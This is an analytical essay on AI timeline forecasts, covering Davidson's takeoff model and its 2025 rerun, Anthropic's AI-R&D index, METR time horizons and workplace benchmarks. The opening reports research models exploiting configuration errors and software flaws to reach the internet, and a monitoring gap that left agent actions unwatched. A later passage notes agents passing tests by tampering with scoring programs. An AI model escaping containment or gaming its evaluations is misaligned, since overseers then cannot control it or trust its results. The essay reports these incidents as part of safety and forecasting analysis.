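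In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, with internet access blocked. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

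These pauses are very short compared with the time covered by a forecast for 2036 or 2060. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 5% in 11 days and about 12% over the length of both pauses combined. Chips kept arriving during the pauses, and other developers could continue their work. A pause would have to last about a year and cover every leading developer to move the forecast date by a year.

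The restrictions that came with the restart could slow progress more than the lost days did, if models learn some useful skills more slowly without the internet. More pauses are quite possible. In October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, described further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. If models keep getting better at breaking out, developers may need longer to make each new one safe enough to train.

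As of late 2026, only the pauses are known to have stopped large training runs, and they delayed OpenAI by less than a month. The chip shortage has raised prices and led to rationing. It may also have slowed training, but companies have published too little about their largest runs since early 2025 to tell. Limits on text, power and money are still projections, mostly expected to take effect between 2028 and 2030. They don't change the growth measured so far, but they make it unsafe to assume the same rate will continue through the 2030s.

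## Feedback from AI that does AI research

Karnofsky expected PASTA to speed up its own improvement, but Cotra's model, which he relied on most for dates, had no term for this. She chose in advance how fast chips and algorithms would improve, so in her model, AI that could do half of an AI researcher's work would not change either rate.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the computation needed to train the final system but added the missing feedback by letting weaker systems help with research along the way. His median year for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework. The feedback doesn't account for all ten years, because he also assumed companies could spend more on training and make up for a weaker model by using more computation to run it.

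### How the loop works

Davidson's model repeats four steps:

1. Spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms multiply to give effective compute.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research.
3. AI's work adds to that of human researchers, so research output rises. The economy grows faster too, which leaves more money for training.
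4. The extra research improves chips and algorithms, and effective compute rises again.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. He counts AI as able to "readily" do a task if an organisation could profitably adapt the AI and its own workflow within a year. Automating the task also requires enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does it. For example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion.

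The most important new input is the gap between AI that can do 20% of these tasks and AI that can do all of them, measured as a ratio of effective compute. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude, from 10^32 to 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. He started the gap at 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars could account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

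His evidence for the size of the gap was weak and supported different estimates. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher, and if each further 10% increase added another 5 points, a brain ten times as large would score 120 points higher. Training a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times the computation, so this suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. But the gap is more than five orders of magnitude if quick feedback is enough to train AI for the first 20% of tasks and the rest need feedback over months.

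The next table shows how long it takes to cross the gap in different versions of his calculation.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple sum, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, with no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI helping | 5 |
| Median over many random settings | 3 |

Feedback therefore shortens the crossing from twelve years to five under his central settings. Under the random settings, the crossing had a 10% chance of taking less than ten months and a 10% chance of taking more than twelve years.

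Whether AI research done by AI keeps accelerating depends largely on how much algorithms improve with each doubling of all past research spending. Davidson estimated that each doubling had produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no other limits, doubling the total research makes algorithms 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but they finish it in 16% less time, and each later doubling is faster still. With 0.8 doublings of efficiency instead of 1.25, each doubling of research would take 15% longer than the last. The historical data on research spending are poor enough that 0.8 is hard to rule out.

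Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation by Davidson, who supposed that by the time AGI arrives, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as when he wrote. A developer that had trained AGI with 10^32 FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the same chips, and they would finish that research in about two weeks, which Davidson rounded up to a month. This assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in each other's way or waiting for chips to test their ideas.

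### How much bottlenecks matter

Davidson allowed for limits on how far AI labour could replace everything else. If AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks and only keeps pace with the people doing the rest, those people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). At 50%, they spend twice as long on each remaining task, so output doubles. Running far more AI on the automated tasks raises output further, but only up to a limit, because extra work on those tasks only partly makes up for a shortage of work on the others. Under Davidson's best guess about how well it does so, the limit is a factor of 1/(1 − *x*)^3.

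| Share of research tasks automated | Lowest speed-up | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The exponent of 3 is a guess based on loosely related economic data. In a post introducing the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated a speed-up of about 1.3 times if AI automates 20% of AI research tasks and 1.8 times if it automates 40%. So in his framework, AI can do a substantial part of the work for some time before progress looks very different.

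Equipment limits output even when AI can do all the thinking. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise hardware research output about a hundredfold and the economy's output only sixfold. In algorithm research, the scarce equipment is chips for running experiments. Developers also need those chips to train models and serve customers, so the 2026 chip shortage directly affects how fast the feedback loop can run.

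### The rerun with newer data

In his 2025 update of Davidson's model, published on the discussion forum LessWrong, John Crox made two changes, which he also tried separately.

| Settings | Year of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's central settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth in inputs only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The change to inputs is the less controversial of the two. It raises growth in effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. Crox got threefold yearly progress in algorithms by keeping Davidson's figure of 1.25 and assuming that research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year.

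Crox's other change rests on a guess that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. He pointed to tests in which they did as well as human researchers given about four hours, and to interviews in which researchers expected help mainly with programming. He acknowledged that this evidence doesn't establish a percentage, and thought anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He put those systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's central settings, AI goes from automating 1% of tasks to all of them as effective FLOP increases by six orders of magnitude, so full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

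The exact percentage makes little difference. Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% would give a requirement of about 5 × 10^32, a difference of less than five months if growth is twelvefold a year. The assumption that the gap stays the same size is the weak point.

With Davidson's central settings, AI can't automate any tasks until effective compute reaches 10^30 FLOP. If it already automates 2.5% of research at 10^27, at least one setting must be wrong, but not necessarily the requirement for full automation. The easy tasks may have been easier than Davidson thought while the hardest ones still need 10^36. Crox instead cuts the requirement by a factor of 5,000. Evidence about the first few per cent of tasks can't show which explanation is right.

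He also tried other assumptions. His conservative scenario starts from 1%, widens the gap to eight orders of magnitude, and greatly slows the growth of computation and algorithms. Full automation then comes around 2035. His aggressive scenario reaches it by the end of 2026 and his central one in 2027 or 2028. The mean is 2030, which is a fairer summary of his results than the model's date of late 2028.

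Little of the shift from 2040 comes from a stronger feedback loop. Crox wrote that his central scenario would reach full automation by 2030 even without help from AI, and that this help brings the date forward by only a year or two. In that scenario, human researchers and investors still account for most of the progress through 2027, and progress speeds up sharply only once AI automates more than 80% of research. The rerun therefore mostly shows how faster-growing inputs and a lower requirement change the date.

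### Objections to the model

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found a related problem in the model's code. The code works out how much computation the easy tasks need from the gap between the requirements for automating 20% and 100% of tasks. Suppose the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP, a thousand times more than Davidson thought, but 20% of tasks still need 10^32. The code then has AI automating its first tasks at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^30, even though nothing about the easy tasks has changed. As a result, investors in the model notice AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

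Davidson thought that if the harder tasks are spread out, the easier ones probably are too. That is a reasonable default, but it makes the model a poor tool for the many people who think language models will soon do routine work but struggle with the rest for decades.

The critic also disputed one of Davidson's general conclusions, that a slower crossing from 20% to 100% means AGI comes earlier if the requirement for AGI is fixed. This holds in the model because a wider gap means AI reaches 20% sooner and has longer to help. In reality, whatever slows the crossing could also make AI less helpful. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, strengthened the bottlenecks and stopped extra running time from substituting for training, AGI came later.

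Another difficulty is that automation creates new tasks. Full automation in the model covers the work people did around 2020, but some of the work people do by 2035 may not exist yet. Davidson suggested including such tasks in the requirement for AGI, but the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives, which the model is supposed to predict.

Davidson also left out the delay between developing an AI model and using it. According to Crox, the interactive version seems to update the largest training run continuously, whereas real developers train for months before they learn whether a new idea worked at full scale. The delay matters most near full automation, when algorithms in Davidson's model improve by several orders of magnitude within a year or two. Trent Kannegieter's review of the report, which Davidson encouraged him to publish, gave five further arguments for later dates.

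One simplification made the model too slow. Davidson assumed that investment would surge at a single moment of "wake-up", when AI could automate 6% of tasks, and his model put this around 2034. Scott Alexander already thought that date was far too conservative in June 2023. Investment in AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so much of the surge has come about eight years early, and it isn't clear that AI could automate 6% of tasks beforehand.

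Alexander worried more generally that forecasters who get a strange result from a model with this many settings tend to reconsider their inputs until the answer looks sensible. The result here, 2043, was very close to what people in the field already believed. The same could be true of Crox's 2.5%, which he chose when predictions of AGI within a few years were becoming common.

### How much AI research AI now does

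In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. At the second-highest level, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below that, "collaborates", AI does large pieces of the work under close direction.

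Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, but no area was fully autonomous. Crox's aggressive scenario, which has full automation by the end of 2026, therefore has very little time left to come true.

The 26% measures something different from the share in Davidson's central scenario, in which AI can automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Davidson counts only tasks that no longer need people, whereas someone still supervises every task that Claude leads. He also weights tasks by pay, and a model could easily lead a quarter of the tasks without replacing a quarter of the payroll. However, the 26% may understate what Claude could do, because the index records only what Anthropic has handed over.

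The rapid rise should also be interpreted with caution. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Because the index uses a threshold, it can also jump when little has changed. If staff had been directing Claude closely on a quarter of tasks and then stepped back slightly, all of those tasks could move from "collaborates" to "leads" within months, even though each might take almost as much human time as before.

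### From share of tasks to speed

Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup is much more modest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

That is about what Davidson's formula predicts. If AI had fully automated 26% of research tasks, the speed-up would be between 1.35 and 2.5, and interpolating between the guesses in his post gives about 1.4. This only weakly confirms his formula, because the 26% isn't the measure he used, but it shows that a large share and a modest speed-up can occur together.

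In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, reported by gentic.news, the median respondent gave a higher estimate, that the company's Mythos Preview model raised their output about fourfold. People are poor judges of how much they would have done without a tool, so the figure may be too high. But both estimates could be right, because producing four times as much of one thing rarely makes a whole project four times as fast.

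As an illustration, take a research project that used to last 100 days, with 40 days of writing code, 20 of checking it and 40 of waiting for experiments to finish:

- If AI writes the code four times as fast, the project takes 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 days, a speed-up of 1.4.
- If AI writes the code instantly, it takes 60 days, a speed-up of 1.7.
- If AI also does all the checking instantly, it takes 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5.

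In the last case, AI does all the work that people used to do, but the project is only two and a half times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to make experiments shorter or choose better ones, so that the project needs fewer.

There are some signs that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next step in a research session with those of its researchers. According to gentic.news, the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step is easier than deciding which project to start, and Anthropic still regards judgement about the latter as people's main advantage. AI has also become much better at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's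 results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

METR, an outside evaluator, has also examined Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next twelve months and thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

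This is the best independent evidence so far, but it is one group's judgement of one company, and outsiders can't check it. It is consistent with Anthropic's more modest estimate for August, since research can be less than twice as fast today and still face no obvious barrier to further gains.

Faster research also brings the date forward by less than a proportional amount. At the measured rates, effective compute grows tenfold every ten months. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and effective compute 45-fold instead of 15-fold. The next tenfold increase would then take about seven months. A 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten the wait by less than a month and a half. To shorten it much more, AI would have to speed up algorithm research several times over or start to increase the supply of chips.

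## Capability tests since 2022

More effective compute brings transformative AI closer only if it makes AI systems more capable. Test scores have risen very fast since 2021, but this alone doesn't show that a forecast was wrong, because its author may have expected fast progress. Checking a forecast requires predictions written down beforehand.

### Predictions about exam questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned such predictions in 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes on each of four benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. The two most notable were MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level).

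In 2021, the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 7% to 52% by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. For that month, the forecasters had predicted about 13% on MATH and about 57% on MMLU, where the best model scored about 68%. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

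Part of the error came from Hypermind's interface, which sometimes stopped people from entering a wide enough range. One forecaster, commenting on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but almost certainly not the MATH result. The forecasters also had little data. Another commenter recalled that the only MATH scores available came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without the step-by-step reasoning that Minerva used.

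The forecasters did, however, overestimate how quickly image classifiers would improve at resisting pictures altered to fool them. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff found that participants in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation. Nobody else had checked that result thoroughly. If it holds, participants underestimated how much performance each FLOP would produce, which is the same mistake Cotra made about algorithms.

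Later forecasts were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median predictions with the best scores of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The predictions were too low for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%), and for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). By 2025, forecasters were anticipating most of the progress that followed, at least over a one-year period.

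### Cotra's prediction for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record for METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. The record was then about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra chose a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster.

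By March she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she didn't take that number literally but noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

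In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range but far below her March guess. OpenAI released Astra in September, so growth at that pace would give roughly 85 hours by the end of December. Cotra's first prediction was probably too low, as she thought, but her correction may have been too large. METR had also added longer tasks by then, so the comparison is loose.

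Cotra doubted that the measure would mean much for tasks longer than a few weeks. Several people can usefully split a month-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging. If large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She expected splitting projects this way to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

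### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then tries every task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

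chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that GPT-5's horizon on METR's first set of tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *b* of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

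The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an AI works on it. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

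| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the tasks to measure reliably |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | newer set of tasks |

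The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the later ones.

### Why the doubling times disagree

The number of months it takes the horizon to double depends on which years and which tasks one includes.

| Set of tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
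|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Revised, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Revised, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Extended, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Revising the tasks made progress look faster, even though METR fitted both trends to mostly the same models. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

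The choice of starting year probably reflects a real change, since developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that this expansion produced a temporary burst of growth, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a large share of the computing budget. The November figure shows no slowdown at 50% reliability, but readers pointed out in the comments that growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3.

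Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. About half of the six doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in that easy stretch, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 makes progress in those years look more impressive than it was.

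Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects METR's time horizons more than their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could change too. This possible bias remains untested.

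### Few long tasks, and mostly software

The January set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a day's work to more than a week's.

Cheating has a similar effect. An agent can pass without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones before settling the scores. Because there are so few long tasks, how strictly METR defines cheating can noticeably change a strong model's horizon.

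METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR times people who know as little about the project as a new hire. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

For the November update, METR added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only a few tasks, but choosing what to test is close to the work that PASTA would have to automate.

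Records from inside AI companies show how agents do on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four- to eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. A curve like METR's through the middle of each range gives a rough horizon:

| Reliability | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
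| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% reliability, the horizon doubled about every five months, slightly more slowly than on METR's tests, but it was still far below a working week. At 80% reliability, it barely changed. The agents finished more of the long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. However, the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, and staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

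Naam did a more careful calculation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He too got about 16 minutes at 80% for OpenAI, and nine for Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He is right that the charts give little indication of how long a real task one can safely hand to an agent. But his argument that real progress is far slower than the charts imply depends on using the 80% level. At 50%, the same records look much closer to METR's trend.

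### A combined index and a saturated mathematics test

Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from many benchmarks, which cover more than software. It puts the scores on one scale and gives harder tests more weight, so readers can compare models released years apart. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162 (90% interval 159 to 166).

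When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, the measured growth of 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen slightly faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

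Those two measures are not entirely independent. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the acceleration both measures show in 2024 could come from a shared flaw. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training.

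In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The scores above predate the change. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses a similar Bayesian approach to divide the index into four abilities. Models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on "fluid intelligence", a difference that a single score does not show.

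The steepest rise came on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September, according to a report that month by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would equal only about 9% on the remaining problems.

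Scores can also depend on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Astra got 99.9% on it with software that OpenAI had tailored to its models, and 62.7% with the organisers' standard software. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, since closed puzzles lack the complexity of the real world. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models struggled to learn from experience on another benchmark, based on a complex board game. Cotra had originally thought transformative AI would need to pick up new skills about as fast as people do.

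### From scores back to the 2021 inputs

The tests support an assumption behind Cotra's model, that capability keeps rising as effective compute does, but they don't support the idea that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Reasoning models raised the ECI more than twice as fast as other models did, and no measured jump in the growth of training compute explains the difference. A tenfold increase in effective compute, measured by how well models predict text, may therefore add more capability now than it did in 2023.

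A score also can't show how much computation transformative AI needs. With ECI scores rising 14 points a year and effective compute growing 15-fold a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 12 points. Grok 4 scored 147 with the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. On that basis, Cotra's original short-horizon median corresponds to a score of about 171 and her medium-horizon median to about 212.

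Models may reach an ECI score of 171 in 2027 if the trend continues, but the index doesn't define a score at which AI becomes transformative. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job competently. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that then led the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

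## Whether language model progress points to economic transformation

Hong's result points to a weak spot in the usual argument from language models to transformation, which goes like this:

- A model that does well on tests can do useful work.
- People and firms will give it that work.
- Once they do so on a large scale, growth will speed up as much as the 2021 definitions require.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to grow by about 30% a year. Karnofsky's, which he calls PASTA, requires AI to automate scientific and technological research. That would take less adoption, because a handful of companies could do it while most offices worked as before. Slow adoption is therefore stronger evidence against Cotra's kind of transformative AI than against Karnofsky's.

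### From test scores to useful work

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it had made them faster.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems METR had when it repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. The ten returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI and the 47 new ones about 4% faster, but neither result rules out zero effect. The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR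 had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low.

It is hard to say how much too low the estimate is. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So including the missing tasks would have changed the estimate substantially only if AI sped them up much more than even the most promising tasks in the sample. That was probably true of some of them, since one programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

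A newer study design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. That 1.8-fold speed-up is large for models released four months apart, but it comes from a pilot on a single task with an exactly measurable result. The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with unaided work.

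People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are higher than anything the trials have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. METR's trial covered that month and measured a slowdown, though in different people. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

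The gap between reported productivity gains and the speedup in model improvement is widest at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees using the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate.

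### Tests built from paid work

Two tests are closer to ordinary jobs. OpenAI's GDPval gives models written assignments from 44 occupations and compares the results with the work of professionals who average 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects, such as a ring design, an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. The RLI has 240 projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI system passes a project if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

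| Test | Best result, autumn 2025 | Best result, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | human graders preferred the AI's work in 47% of cases | AI graders preferred the human's work in under 5% of cases |
| RLI | 2.5% of projects passed | 15.8% of projects passed |

Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes part of the original gap to GDPval's instructions, which describe each task in detail, whereas real clients leave much unsaid. By mid-2026 the gap had become enormous, but the newer GDPval figure, from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, depends on AI graders.

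The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives some idea of how much the grader matters. The Center built an AI judge, tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but anyone who opened the 3D model could see that it didn't match the picture. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order. AI grading is therefore decent evidence that models have improved on GDPval, but not that they beat professionals 95% of the time.

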